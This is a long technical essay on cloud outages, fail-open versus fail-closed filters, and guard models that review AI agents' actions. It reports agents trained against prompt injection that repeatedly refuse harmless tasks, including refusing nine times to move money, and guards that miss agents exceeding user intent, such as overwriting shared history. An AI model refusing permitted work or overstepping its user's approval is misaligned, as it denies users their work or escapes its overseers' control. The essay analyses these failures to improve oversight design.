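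The engineers repairing the database faced the same kind of lockout as OpenAI's engineers, because many of their repair tools relied on the broken enactor. Hundreds of alarms also went off, and the team needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records at 2:25 AM. Some customers then waited up to 15 minutes more, because DNS caches had stored the empty answer. At OpenAI, caches had hidden a fault by holding good answers.

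### Leases and health checks that kept the outage going

DynamoDB was working for everyone by 2:40 AM, but the wider outage lasted almost twelve more hours. Two systems that track servers did much to prolong it.

One was a lease manager, which contacts each of AWS's physical servers every few minutes to renew a lease. AWS won't start new virtual machines on a server without a current lease. (A virtual machine is a share of a server that a customer rents and uses as a computer.) The manager relied on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy. At 2:25 AM the manager began to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it was another metastable failure sustained by retries.

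AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several fixes, and at 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, emptying those machines' queues. By 5:28 AM every server in the region had a lease.

AWS could then start new virtual machines, but it had a backlog of network settings to send out, and for a time many of the new machines couldn't communicate. This confused the health checks of another AWS product, the Network Load Balancer, which spreads incoming connections over a customer's servers. The failure built up in stages:

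1. The checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy, and later checks succeeded.
2. Each failure took load balancer nodes and servers out of DNS, and the next success put them back.
3. The alternating results added load to the checking system itself, which slowed down and ran its checks late.
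4. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. In a failover, as AWS explains in its guidance on load balancers, DNS stops giving out the address of the affected zone.
5. The remaining zones received the traffic of the zones that had gone. Where they lacked the capacity, connections failed.

The last stage can do damage even when a customer isn't running close to its limit. If three zones can each take 100 connections a second and 210 arrive, each zone handles 70. When failover removes one healthy zone, the other two get 105 each, which is more than they can take.

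AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy load balancers and servers back into service. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. The network settings did not return to normal until 10:36 AM, so the system ran for an hour with the original disturbance still present and automatic failover off. Few outages allow such a direct comparison of a system with and without its oversight layer, though this one is imperfect because the network delays were already easing and because AWS counts the load balancer disruption as lasting until 2:09 PM, when engineers turned failover back on.

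Other automation removed machines when AWS could not easily replace them. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks led to the termination of machines that run part of Lambda, which executes customers' code on demand, and left that part short of capacity. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces its machines when their credentials expire. It began replacements it couldn't finish, and the clusters waiting for new machines stopped answering queries. AWS staff restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on October 21, more than a day after repairing the DNS records.

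Outages on this scale are rare. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to October 25, 2025. That is about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this one event. Failover should not stay off, because it also moves traffic away from zones that have really failed.

### Keeping the cost of observation fixed

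Alternating results could overload AWS's checking system because its workload depended on what it found. AWS already had a design that avoids this problem and used it for the health checks in Route 53, its DNS service. MacCárthaigh (2023), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, calls the design "constant work". A health checker that can handle up to 10,000 tests sends out 10,000 results every time, even if customers have set up only ten tests and the other 9,990 results are dummies. Other machines combine the results and send the DNS servers a fixed-size table every few seconds, which the servers consult for every lookup.

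If a zone loses power and tens of thousands of tests fail together, the amount of work in this process stays the same. The more obvious design, in which each failure edits the DNS records, could require millions of edits during the outage. The fixed table also makes a separate repair routine unnecessary, because a server that misses one copy gets a complete new one a few seconds later.

Dummy results take almost no resources to send, but constant work is wasteful when the work is expensive. A website that needs 100 servers at its busiest may need only 50 at night, and MacCárthaigh accepts that such a site should adjust how many it runs. AWS's *REL04-BP03 Do constant work* recommends the pattern to customers, with health checks as its example, but rates the risk of ignoring it as low, which seems an underestimate after the events of October 20.

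OpenAI's telemetry service needed a different limit, one that holds as the cluster grows. The simplest is to have only one collector per cluster query the API servers, so that the load grows with the number of nodes instead of its square. In the 7,500-node example, one request a minute would use half a second of computing time each minute instead of more than an hour.

Monitoring can also do harm by checking too often. CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%* describes Fluent Bit, a program that collects logs on OpenAI's machines. It checked a log file's size every time another program wrote to the file, which on busy machines meant millions of needless checks. An engineer changed one line of its settings so that it checked at fixed intervals, as often as once a second for the busiest programs. Its processor use fell by half, which freed 30,000 processor cores for ChatGPT and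 other work. Under the earlier setting, OpenAI had also lost some logs, because the busiest machines limited Fluent Bit's processor time and it then dropped data. Cloudflare's debugging tools consumed processor time in a similar way during an outage.

Sampling reduces the monitoring load further. OpenAI handles more than nine petabytes of logs a day and samples them under rules it can change as conditions change. Measuring 400 randomly chosen nodes is enough to estimate the share of unhealthy nodes to within about five percentage points, whether the cluster has 7,500 nodes or 75,000. The sample size should be a fixed number, because a fixed percentage still grows with the cluster. But a sample of 400 from 7,500 nodes has only about a 5% chance of including any particular node, so sampling is a poor way to find a single unhealthy node.

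### Limiting what a health check can remove

OpenAI set a limit on automatic removal of machines years before its telemetry outage. The database behind one of its research clusters reached its storage limit and stopped accepting updates. Every machine in the cluster then failed its health check, and the autoscaler, which adds and removes machines, moved to terminate all of them. OpenAI reported in 2018 that its engineers had raised the storage limit and changed the autoscaler to take no action if it would terminate more than half of the cluster.

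Half is a good limit for preventing total loss, but it can be too high for a busy service. If a service normally uses a share u of its capacity, automation can remove at most 1 − u before the remaining machines are overloaded. At 70% use that is 30%, which is less than one zone out of three. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover, and it would make sense to base that limit on the load at the time.

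A limit on how many servers health checks can remove may keep broken servers in use, but this does less harm than it seems to. If 60 of 100 servers fail their checks while there is enough traffic to fill 70, a 30% limit keeps 70 servers in use. Removing all 60 would leave 40 to handle the same traffic.

If the checks are right and the 60 are dead, only 40 of the 70 servers still receiving traffic are working. Each gets exactly as much traffic as it can handle, so 40 of every 70 requests get an answer. Removing all 60 dead servers would send everything to the 40 working ones, which could still answer at most 40 of every 70 requests, and might answer far fewer once queues and retries built up. If the checks are wrong and the 60 are healthy, the service with the limit answers every request, while the service without it is needlessly overloaded.

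When most servers fail their health checks together, the checks themselves may be wrong. Three servers that are each down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will all be down together only one millionth of the time. If all three fail a check at once, they almost certainly share a cause, such as a power cut or a broken connection to the checker. Route 53 allows for this by treating all the servers as healthy when every one fails, and it keeps sending them traffic, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems*. This does little harm even if the checks are right, because there is nowhere better to send the traffic. It also helps when an overload makes servers fail one after another, since the traffic spreads over all of them again.

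A rule that takes effect only when every server has failed would not have helped customers who lost one healthy zone out of three on October 20. Kubernetes has a safeguard that takes effect earlier. When a node stops reporting, Kubernetes normally waits five minutes and then evicts the programs on it so that they can run elsewhere, clearing one node every ten seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, if at least 55% of the nodes in a zone look unhealthy, it slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. In a zone where 600 out of 1,000 nodes look unhealthy, clearing them takes nearly 17 hours instead of 100 minutes, which gives engineers time to find out what is wrong.

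If every node in one zone looks unhealthy while other zones are fine, Kubernetes evicts at the normal rate, because the purpose of having several zones is to move work out of one that fails. If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, Kubernetes treats this as a lost connection between the control plane and the nodes, and evicts nothing. Amazon's managed version raises the 50-node threshold to 100,000, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, so in nearly any cluster evictions from a zone stop completely once the 55% mark is reached.

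### Access that survives the failure

OpenAI's engineers needed a way back into their control plane, which limits on removal would not have given them. After the outage, the company planned "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the API servers that would work however busy the servers were. One way to provide it is to reserve some of the servers' capacity for engineers. OpenAI also planned to make its services depend less on the control plane for DNS, so that losing the control plane would no longer stop the models from answering users.

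Emergency access can fail because of a dependency that nobody considered. AWS had designed the enactor to work in the worst outages, so the enactor used Route 53 for its lock instead of DynamoDB. But the engineers' tools depended on the enactor running. AWS's customers met a similar failure when they tried to report problems. The support site moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass the account lookup system if that system didn't respond. But during the outage the system responded with invalid answers, and the site turned legitimate customers away for almost three hours.

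A simpler emergency control is a switch that freezes automation in its current state. By 5:38 AM on October 20, AWS had switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region, because the same fault could have occurred in any of them. The existing DNS records kept working. The team couldn't add capacity through the automation while it was off, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead, so it could wait. By October 28 it had installed a fix in every region and turned the automation back on.

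Freezing works only if the last state was good. Freezing protected the other regions, but in Northern Virginia the live record was already empty, and engineers had to restore it by hand.

Howard also described a problem with keeping a separate process for emergencies. If everyday DNS changes went through a slow, careful process and urgent ones through a fast one, there would be fewer everyday plans, which would have made the October fault much less likely. But engineers would use the fast process so rarely that they couldn't be sure it worked. Sending all changes through one process tests it constantly, but a failure then affects everyday and urgent changes alike. Regular drills can test a separate emergency process, and OpenAI said it would run drills in which it deliberately rolls out bad changes and cuts the data plane off from the control plane.

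## Filters that stop all traffic when they break

A filter sits in the path of users' traffic, unlike a health check, which sends separate test requests. When a filter breaks, it can therefore stop an otherwise healthy service. Suppose a service works 99.95% of the time, its filter works 99.9% of the time, and the two fail independently. Users can get an answer only when both work, which is 99.85% of the time. The filter triples the downtime, from about 22 minutes a month to about 65.

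This assumes that the filter fails closed, meaning that the service blocks everything when the filter breaks. If the filter fails open, the service keeps running but lets everything through unchecked. If nobody chooses between the two, the outcome depends on how the surrounding software responds to an error instead of a verdict. Three large outages of cloud and network services in 2025 show how serious the result can be, although no AI model malfunctioned in any of them.

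### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Whenever a customer's program sends an API request to Google's cloud services, a policy checker called Service Control confirms that the caller has permission and is within its quota. This checker failed worldwide on June 12, 2025, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an outage notice from Ventrata, a Google customer.

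Two weeks earlier, Google had added extra quota checks. It installed the new code one region at a time as a precaution, but the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, somebody made such a change and left fields blank by mistake. Google's database copied the new policy to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

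Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new feature had an off switch, which Google calls a red button. The switch was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40.

Smaller regions then began to recover, but in some larger ones so many copies of Service Control restarted at once, with no random delay to spread them out, that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's public status page ran on the same infrastructure, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

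The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes observed the outage from outside Google. Its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that requests from the fitness service Fitbit timed out or returned server errors in some parts of the world and succeeded in others, while requests from Spotify consistently returned a code meaning that the caller had no permission. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control kept running despite the blank fields but read them as granting no permissions. If so, those failures were more misleading than the crashes, because a wrong denial looks like a normal decision.

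Google has promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour uses some extra capacity and does little other harm. But if permission checks failed open, one customer might be able to read another's data. The division matters more than the change to failing open, because it lets a quota check break without taking down the permission checks.

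Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, couldn't tell whether the Google Cloud outage fitted his conjecture about reliability features, because quotas may exist to limit customers' bills rather than to protect the service. Either way, the new check caused the outage, since the requests would have gone through without it.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's bot filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Site owners write rules that block requests with suspicious scores. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to make each prediction. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network at once because attackers change tactics quickly.

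On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure and reliable. The query then began to return duplicate rows. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the model normally used about 60 features, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, accepted at most 200, a limit meant to stop the filter from using too much memory.

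Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The new proxy had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept traffic moving but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Customers without bot rules noticed nothing, but those who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

So the old proxy failed open for some customers and closed for others, depending on rules they had written for a different purpose. A score of zero should mean that the model judged that a request came from a bot. Requests it never judged need a separate value, such as "unknown", so that site owners can decide in advance how to treat them.

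Other Cloudflare products also had failures that morning. The email filter lost access to a list of suspicious addresses but kept delivering mail. It caught somewhat less spam, with no serious effect on customers. Access, which checks people's identity before they can use a company's internal applications, blocked most people who tried to log in. Nobody got through without a check, and people who had already logged in could keep working. Both products failed in a sensible way, because letting in a little extra spam does much less harm than letting a stranger into a company's systems.

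Engineers took a long time to find the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file generated every five minutes could be either good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down as well.

Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed responses, because they used a lot of processor time attaching extra information to every unhandled error. Many customers couldn't log in to their control panels because the login page depended on another Cloudflare bot check, which had also failed.

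At 14:24 UTC engineers stopped the production of new files and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts, together with retries, then overloaded the control panel for most of another hour.

The outage of December 5, 2025 began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Engineers wanted the company's firewall to examine up to a megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes, and they introduced this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off with the killswitch, which sends commands to every server within seconds.

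The rule the engineers disabled had the action "execute", which tells the proxy to run a second set of rules. They had never used the killswitch on a rule of that type. The old proxy correctly skipped the second set, but then looked for its results, found none, and returned an error to the visitor. The bug had been in the code for years. The errors affected sites that used both the old proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules, which together accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic, and lasted until engineers reversed the command 25 minutes later.

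The new proxy, which had crashed in November while the old one kept traffic moving, was unaffected in December because its programming language prevents this kind of error. After the November outage, Cloudflare had decided that a proxy with a faulty configuration should return to a known good configuration or let traffic through without scoring it. It believed its planned changes would have helped in December, but it hadn't finished installing them.

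### Guard models as another thing that can break

A safety filter for AI models failed in much the same way on February 27, 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traces the incident to a configuration change in the filtering service that supports all its Gemini models. Certain requests then caused faults that reduced the filter's capacity, and many customers received overload errors for nearly two hours. Google reported no fault in the models.

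Customers who paid by use mostly got error 429, which normally means that the caller has sent too many requests or used up its allowance. In this case the filter had run short of capacity, so a developer who believed the error would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Google's engineers undid the change and added servers to the filter.

Agents depend on such filters more than chatbots do, because a guard model may have to approve every action in a long task. Suppose the guard is available 99.9% of the time and a task has 50 actions. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all 50 work is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so at least one check fails in about one task in twenty. For a task with 500 actions, the chance that every check works drops to about 61%.

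If failures are scattered like this, a single retry raises the figure for 50 actions to 99.995%. But much of a service's downtime tends to come in a few long outages. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If those minutes come in a single outage, only about one in 400 hour-long tasks overlaps with it. Retries don't help those tasks, though, and every agent that uses the guard stops at the same time. When the guard and the agent's own model run on the same servers, some of this downtime doesn't add to the time the agent is stopped, because the agent would have stopped anyway.

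Guard models also use computing power. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get its Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 more refusals.

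Newer classifiers need much less extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives 3.5%, but as a share of the computing used by the previous classifiers. Those added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, so the two figures are consistent.

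Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very small classifier, called a probe, reads calculations the model has already made while producing its answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. Fairly frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

This arrangement should also make the guard less likely to interrupt a task. If the probe flags 5% of actions, a task with 50 actions needs the larger classifier only two or three times, and the chance that a broken classifier holds up the task falls from about 5% to 0.25%. The probe itself adds little risk of interruption because it runs as part of the model.

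A guard's average delay is a poor guide to its longest delay. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which text that an agent read made a reasoning guard run 13 to 63 times longer. Limiting the guard's reasoning would cap the delay, but the system would still have to fail open or fail closed whenever the guard reached the limit.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly fails closed. By default, a guard model now reviews its actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this adds a small number of tokens to each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it.

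Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese edition of its error guide, lists several ways the review can fail. The guard model may be unavailable, or the session may be too long for it to read. The guide also lists an error message for when another safety filter refuses the guard's request. The guard has to read dangerous material to judge it, so the other filter may wrongly treat its request as dangerous.

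### The cost of blocking and the cost of letting through

Let p be the chance that an item is harmful, H the harm it would do, and B the harm done by blocking it. Letting the item through does pH of harm on average, so a broken check should block it (fail closed) if pH is greater than B and let it through (fail open) if pH is smaller. The table applies this rule to three cases with invented figures.

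| Unchecked item | Chance of harm | Cost if harmful | Expected harm | Cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop chatbot's reply | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $0.01 | $0.10 | Fail open |
| Deleting customer records that have no backup | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $50 | Fail closed |
| Deleting the same records with a working backup | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 | $50 | Fail open |

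If the shop's filter breaks for long enough to affect 10,000 replies, failing open costs about $100 in complaints and apologies, while failing closed costs $1,000 in lost sales. Blocking the deletion of customer records delays an employee's work by an hour, but it avoids an expected loss ten times as large as the cost of that delay. If the records are backed up, failing open becomes the better choice for deletions too, even if the guard breaks and the agent makes mistakes as often as before. A backup may therefore be a better investment than a second guard.

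A chat reply isn't always the safer case, though. Suppose a reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping somebody build a weapon that does a billion dollars of damage. The expected harm is a dollar, more than the ten cents it costs to block the reply. With a two-stage filter, a company could block only the exchanges that the probe has flagged while the larger classifier is down.

The chance of harm can also change when the check breaks. The shop's filter should fail open as long as fewer than one reply in 1,000 is harmful. If people learn that the filter is down and rush to exploit it, the share might rise to one in 100. The expected harm is then a dollar a reply, and the filter should fail closed. The same applies when an attacker has broken the filter, which engineers may not know for some time. Cloudflare's team spent part of its November outage preparing for an attack that wasn't happening.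 A check that protects something valuable therefore shouldn't fail open just because harmful requests are usually rare.

Blocking tends to become more expensive with time. If holding up the deletion costs $50 an hour, the delay costs more than the expected harm of $500 once it lasts more than ten hours. By then the company would do better to have somebody examine the command or make the missing backup than to keep waiting for the guard. It makes sense to give a fail-closed rule a deadline after which a named person has to decide.

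Customers of the same filter may also want different things when it breaks. A bank may prefer that its website go down rather than let bots try stolen passwords on it, while a newspaper may prefer to stay online even if bots get through. Cloudflare plans to let customers of some services choose.

### Last good versions, backup checks and read-only operation

When a new file or set of rules won't load, many filters can keep using the last good version instead of blocking or allowing everything. Engineers ended Cloudflare's November outage by installing an old file by hand. A proxy could do the same automatically by testing each new file before discarding the old one. This would have weakened bot detection only slightly, since a bot filter that is a few hours out of date still recognises most bots.

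Old data is riskier for a permission check. If a company dismisses an employee at noon and the checker is using the morning's list, the employee can still get in. Such a list needs an expiry time, which can be short for administrators and longer for people who can only read public documents. Reusing the last version also doesn't help when the filter's own program is at fault, or when that version only appeared to be good.

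**A simpler backup check** can take over when the main one is down. A short list of written rules can be used without a model to recognise a command that deletes a database, though not to judge an unusual command in context. Suppose an agent wants to send an email with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1,000 of harm, and blocking it costs 50 cents. The expected harm is $1, so the email should wait. If a backup check catches 70% of harmful emails, the expected harm of an email it approves falls to about 30 cents. That is less than the cost of blocking it, so the agent can send it.

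The backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main check, as the identical computers on the Ariane 5 rocket did. If Claude Code's usual guard model isn't available from the customer's provider, the program generally has the agent's own model review the actions. This keeps the agent running, but the reviewer may miss the same problems the agent does. Claude Code's written rules for blocking particular tools are more independent, and they apply in every mode. During the November outage, Cloudflare moved two of its services to the older proxy. That proxy had the same faulty file but did less damage, so a backup with a different weakness was still useful.

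In **read-only operation**, an agent can keep searching files and drafting changes, but it can't apply them until the guard is working again. If 40 of a task's 50 actions only read information, only the other ten need the guard. At 99.9% availability, this lowers the chance of an interruption from about 5% to 1%, and an interrupted agent can often do other work while it waits.

Claude Code has a planning mode like this, in which the agent explores a project and writes a plan but doesn't edit the source code. When the guard is unavailable in this mode, commands on a built-in read-only list can still run, and other commands need the user's approval. The list must be chosen carefully, because an action that changes nothing on the user's computer can still do harm, such as a request that sends private data to an outside website. Once the guard returns, held-back changes should go through gradually,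 or they may overload it again.

### Staged rules and tested switches

In all three outages of 2025, a change reached the whole network within seconds or minutes. Google had installed its new code region by region but sent the policy that triggered that code to every region at once. Cloudflare increased the firewall's inspection limit gradually but sent the killswitch command to every server at once. Both companies released code more cautiously than data, although a filter's behaviour depends as much on its rules and settings as on its program. Both have since promised to release data changes in stages too.

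Cloudflare's December failure would probably have been much smaller if the change had gone to 1% of servers first and an alert had reversed it automatically. The automated alerts went off three minutes after the change, so about 0.28% of traffic would have failed for a few minutes, compared with 28% for 25 minutes. The alerts would have had to compare the changed servers with the others, because such a small rise in errors might not stand out in figures for the whole network.

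Staging updates to security filters gives attackers a delay to exploit, but the delay can be short. Cloudflare could send each new bot file to 1% of its servers first and to the rest five minutes later. A rule against an attack in progress might justify a faster rollout. If changes to global quotas are staged, a customer could have one limit in Iowa and another in London until the change is complete. Hochstein wondered whether such a mismatch would cause a future Google outage, though a brief mismatch seems much easier to tolerate than a worldwide crash.

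Staging also works only if the changed code runs during the early stages. Google's new quota check was rolled out to every region without ever running. Google wrote that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault in testing. Hochstein doubted this, because the flag alone would not have produced the policy that made the code crash. A better test would have sent policies of the new kind to a single region, including some with missing and oversized fields.

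The off switch needs its own tests. Google's red button ended the crashes, but it took about 15 minutes to prepare after engineers had found the cause, and the mass restart afterwards overloaded the database. A drill that only confirmed that the button turned the feature off would have missed the overload. The drill has to continue until the service is handling normal traffic again, and include a region large enough that restarting it could overload the database.

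Cloudflare's killswitch had worked well before, but only on other kinds of rule. The company names four actions that a rule can take: block, log, skip and execute. With two versions of the proxy, there are eight combinations to test, one of which contained the fault. Engineers could test all eight on a few servers whenever they change the proxy or add a new kind of rule.

A killswitch has to be fast because its main purpose is to stop a rule that is already doing harm. The testing tool that Cloudflare turned off on December 5 had no effect on customers' traffic, so the company could have made the change over an hour, starting with a few servers. Instead, its engineers followed the standard killswitch procedure, which used the fast route. The procedure should reserve that route for emergencies and send every other command through the gradual one, which would also test the switch regularly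 on real traffic.

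## Refusals that agents treat as errors

A filter that is working normally can still stop a harmless task by refusing one step, and so can a model whose training has made it too cautious. Some agent software treats the refusal like a garbled answer, as an error that another attempt might fix.

In an example from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report in the documents folder. The model has tools for listing and reading files.

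1. The model replies that it can't access files.
2. The software finds no valid command in the reply. It adds a note that the last attempt failed, suggests another approach and calls the model again.
3. The model refuses again.
4. This continues until the task reaches its limit of ten steps and times out.

This is a refusal cascade, a run of refusals in which software treats each refusal as an error and asks again. Each refusal leads to one more, so R is 1 and only the step limit ends the loop. The same model found the report in two steps before the training that made it cautious. If the log records only a timeout, an engineer may wrongly suspect a slow server.

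### When asking again helps

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests. If it refuses at random, three attempts at the same request will all fail one time in a thousand. But if it always refuses the same tenth of requests, perhaps because they contain a certain word, three attempts fail as often as one. The refusal rate is 10% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to predict whether retries will work. The developer can find out by sending the refused requests again and counting how many get through.

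When an agent retries after a refusal, the conversation now includes the refusal and the note about it, so the model isn't answering the same input again. Earlier turns can change a model's answer greatly. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave models the same harmful requests after different numbers of ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of the requests when they came first and on 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks. More caution was welcome in that case, but the result is a reason not to treat attempts within one conversation as independent.

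### An experiment with 97 harmless tasks

Li and Zhao studied models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that places instructions to the agent in a file or web page. This training acts as a kind of filter inside the model. They tested three versions: StruQ, which uses tags to separate instructions from data; SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones; and Meta's own version of SecAlign. The agents had ten steps to complete each of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

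| Model and defence | Refused at first step | Invalid first step | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.0% | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

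SecAlign raised timeouts from 13.4% to 36.1% of tasks on Llama-3 and from 49.5% to 99.0% on Mistral. The paper's abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for undefended models, but the 99% comes from Mistral and the 13% from Llama-3. Meta's version of SecAlign timed out on 14.4% of tasks, barely above the rate for undefended Llama-3, so training a model to resist injection doesn't have to cause cascades.

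At the first step, the model had seen only its instructions and the task, so file contents could not have triggered a refusal. Later steps are harder to interpret because the researchers added attack-like phrases to 30% of the tool results to test whether the wording alone would disrupt the models. Agents that read ordinary files might time out less often.

StruQ on Llama-3 failed the first step in 75 of the 97 tasks, yet it completed 78 tasks (80.4%). The other 19 timed out, so it must have completed at least 56 of the 75 tasks in which the first step failed. For SecAlign on Llama-3, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 11 out of 46.

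The likely reason is that StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, while SecAlign's were refusals. Telling a model that its last attempt failed can lead it to write the command differently, but doesn't remove whatever made it refuse. So retries are better at fixing malformed commands than at overcoming refusals. They don't always fix malformed commands, though. StruQ on Mistral produced them about as often and timed out on 85.6% of tasks. The model also has to be able to correct itself.

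Some of StruQ's recoveries on Llama-3 may not be real. Forty of its tasks ended within two steps, but only 22 began with a valid command. So at least 18 times, the agent failed its first step and finished on its second, which left no step for using a tool. Every task in the experiment either timed out or counted as complete, so apparently no agent finished with a wrong answer. That would be surprising for models this small, and "complete" may mean only that the agent declared itself done.

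Counting only first-step failures would have missed much of the damage on Mistral. With SecAlign, 52 tasks began with a valid command, and at least 51 of those timed out. In one, the user asked the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if the balance was above $1,000. The agent found a balance of $1,247.50, then refused nine times to continue.

The defence training caused the failures. Li and Zhao describe the retry loop as amplifying small failures, but they had no comparison without retries. Without retries, each first-step refusal would have ended the task immediately, so retrying can't have lowered the number of completed tasks. It did waste up to nine model calls on each failure and delay when the user learned of it. On Mistral with SecAlign, nearly all the model calls went to tasks that never finished. On a busy service, those calls would also take capacity from other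 users.

The researchers turned off randomness in the models' word choice, so the same conversation would always get the same reply. Many products leave it on, which makes a retry somewhat more likely to succeed. The models tested are also far weaker than those companies use for agents in late 2026.

### Small error rates over long tasks

A guard model that is almost always right can still interrupt most long tasks because, as with guard outages, small risks add up over many checks. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. At a rate of 8.5%, the chance exceeds 50% after eight checks.

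If every wrong block ended the task, fewer than half of the 200-check tasks would finish. If the agent could find another acceptable way to proceed after nine out of ten wrong blocks, only 0.04% of checks would end a task, and about 92% of the tasks would finish. Helping the agent recover this often would raise the completion rate as much as a guard that made one-tenth as many wrong blocks.

Wrong blocks probably aren't independent, though. Suppose the guard wrongly blocks nothing in 49 out of 50 projects, but 20% of actions in the last one because it doesn't recognise that company's servers. The average is still 0.4%, but now only 2% of tasks have any wrong blocks, and each of those has about 40. The average false positive rate can be the same whether the tool is a small nuisance for everyone or unusable for a few customers, so it is worth measuring the rate for each project as well.

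### Auto mode's two checks and its limit on denials

The rates of 8.5% and 0.4% come from auto mode, the guard-model review in Claude Code. Anthropic launched it on March 24, 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the guard checks in two stages, like the newer classifiers Anthropic uses against weapons requests. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

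The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can reduce false positives but can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly overturns a block. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. In 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

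In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement on running without checks and arguably worse than careful human approval, though people approve nearly every request they see.

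When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the action's result, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. This is a better kind of retry than the one in Li and Zhao's software, because the agent learns what to change. Anthropic reports that the agent usually needs one extra attempt after a false positive. In most sessions, however, the reason is now just the name of the rule that the action broke, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

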